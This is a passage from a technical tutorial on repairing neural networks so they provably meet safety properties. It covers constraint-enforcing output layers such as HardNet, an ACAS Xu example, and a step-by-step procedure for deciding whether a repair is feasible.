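The tool optimises average accuracy and does not check any safety property, so its results are not evidence about feasibility, whether or not it succeeds. The new block may also lack operations that the old one had, which can eliminate solutions that existed before the search. An engineer could still use the search to propose a new architecture and then run the repair loop on it.

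### Output layers that enforce the property

An additional output layer can make violations impossible. For a single linear requirement, a(x) · y ≤ b(x), the layer replaces the network's output f(x) with the nearest permitted one:

f(x) − (a(x)/‖a(x)‖²) · max(0, a(x) · f(x) − b(x)).

If the outputs already meet the requirement, the layer leaves them unchanged. In an example from Min and Azizan, the first of two outputs must be at least x times the second. At x = 1, the layer changes outputs of 3 and 5 to 4 and 4.

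Min and Azizan's method, HardNet, handles several requirements of the form bˡ(x) ≤ A(x)y ≤ bᵘ(x). It moves each of the values A(x)f(x) into its permitted range by making the smallest change to the outputs that produces these values. This takes a single pass, without an iterative solver. The rows of A(x) must be linearly independent so that correcting one value does not disturb another. A(x) can therefore have no more rows than the network has outputs. They prove that networks with this layer can still approximate all functions that meet the requirements.

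With such a layer, even a network that always outputs zero can satisfy the running example. The layer raises the output to 0.5 for x between 0.4 and 0.6 and leaves it at zero elsewhere, so the output jumps at x = 0.4 and x = 0.6. If jumps are unacceptable, the engineer can use a lower limit that rises gradually from 0 at x = 0.3 to 0.5 at x = 0.4 and falls in the same way after x = 0.6. Where jumps are acceptable, such a layer can even satisfy the example with two touching regions.

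HardNet's guarantee assumes that, for every input, some output meets all the requirements. In the contradictory version of the running example, the lower limit at x = 0.55 is 0.5 and the upper limit is 0.4. HardNet's formula would change an output of 0 to 0.5 and an output of 1 to 0.4, each of which violates one property. It would leave an output of 0.45 unchanged even though 0.45 violates both properties, and it would not signal an error in any of these cases.

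Newer layers accept more kinds of requirements. *CAffNet* (2026) handles any number of linear inequalities that depend on the input, and does not require their coefficient rows to be independent. *HardNet++* (2026) handles nonlinear requirements by repeatedly approximating them with linear ones and moving the output part of the way towards the permitted set. But no layer can satisfy requirements that contradict each other at an input. Before relying on such a layer, an engineer has to rule out inputs where this happens or specify what the system does when they occur.

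A much simpler layer is enough for φ2. Let s₀ be the score for "clear of conflict" and s₁ to s₄ the other four. The layer replaces s₀ with

min(s₀, max(s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄)),

so "clear of conflict" can at most tie for the highest score, which φ2 allows. This takes four ReLUs, plus units that carry the scores forward. (Networks with layers that correct the order of their scores in this way are sometimes called self-correcting.) The aircraft follows the advice with the lowest score, and the layer changes s₀ only when it is the highest. The advice therefore stays the same at every input, except where the other four scores are all equal. An engineer could make all 45 ACAS Xu networks satisfy φ2 in this way with practically no effect on what the aircraft does, which also shows how weakly φ2 constrains the advice.

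An output can satisfy the property and still be poor, because the layer usually moves a badly wrong output only as far as the nearest limit. Training with the layer in place can improve the result, but *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) notes that it is less well understood how close such training comes to the best permitted function, particularly when the layer changes the output a lot. Rounding can push an output that lies exactly on a limit past it, so enforcing a slightly stricter limit is safer. The layer processes one input at a time, so it cannot by itself enforce properties that compare different inputs, such as global robustness.

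### A decision procedure

When an ordinary repair attempt fails, the following checks help to decide what to change. The first three do not depend on the architecture, so if one of them reveals a conflict, enlarging the network cannot fix it.

1. **Do the requirements agree at each input?** For every group of properties that apply at a common input, look for an output that meets them all. If the permitted sets are polytopes, this is a linear program, and by Helly's theorem it is enough to check groups of up to d + 1 properties for d outputs. If no such output exists, no function satisfies the specification, and someone has to change it. Properties that compare different inputs need a separate check, such as the chain argument for global robustness.

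2. **Do they agree with the data?** Add the accuracy constraints and repeat the check at each data point. A conflict with a hard constraint again rules out every function. If the constraint allows some errors, count how many errors the conflicts force. The remedy is to correct the labels, relax the accuracy constraint or weaken the property.

3. **Is there enough room between regions?** Replace each input set with its closure and check again. A new conflict rules out every continuous network, although an output layer that can jump may still work. Then compare regions that require different outputs. If the output must change by at least G over a distance D, limiting the Lipschitz constant to less than G/D makes the problem infeasible for every architecture. If there is no conflict, the permitted sets are convex and every input leaves some margin, then a large enough network exists, provided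 its weights are unbounded.

4. **Can the last layer do it?** Solve a linear program for the last layer, using the accuracy constraints and the counterexamples collected so far. If it has no solution, the Farkas multipliers prove that no last layer works with the current features. If it has one, the verifier still has to check the rest of the input set.

5. **Would unfreezing layers help?** Look for inputs that have the same features but need different outputs. Such a pair proves that no later layers can work, whatever their size, so the change has to come earlier in the network. Otherwise, free more layers and resume the loop. A verified repair settles the question. A failed gradient-based search leaves it open, while an "unsat" answer from an exact solver or a δ-decision procedure proves that the parameter set contains no solution.

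6. **Does a capacity bound apply?** Use a theorem that covers this specification, such as the monotonicity argument or the limit on narrow networks. If it excludes the architecture, further training is pointless. If no known theorem does, the architecture may still be too small.

7. **Enlarge the network.** Widen or deepen it without changing its function and resume the loop, or add an output layer that enforces the property. Each new ReLU can double the number of activation patterns that an exact verifier has to consider, so it is better to grow in small steps.

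For the running example with one hidden ReLU, the first three checks find no conflict. The permitted sets are convex and leave some slack, so some large enough network satisfies the property. The linear program for the last layer has no solution. No layers are frozen, and the monotonicity argument proves that one hidden ReLU is too few. Adding a second solves the problem.

For networks as large as those in ACAS Xu, the fifth and sixth checks will often be inconclusive. The engineer then has to enlarge the network without knowing whether this is necessary. A larger network that passes verification proves only that the larger architecture has a solution. The seven-ReLU patch solves the running example, for instance, but two ReLUs are enough. The larger network may have succeeded because its training started from a better point or had more ways to reduce the loss.

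If the size of the network matters, the engineer can train the original architecture to imitate the larger network and run the verifier on the result. If the trained network passes and meets the accuracy constraints, the original problem was feasible. A failure doesn't settle whether it was.
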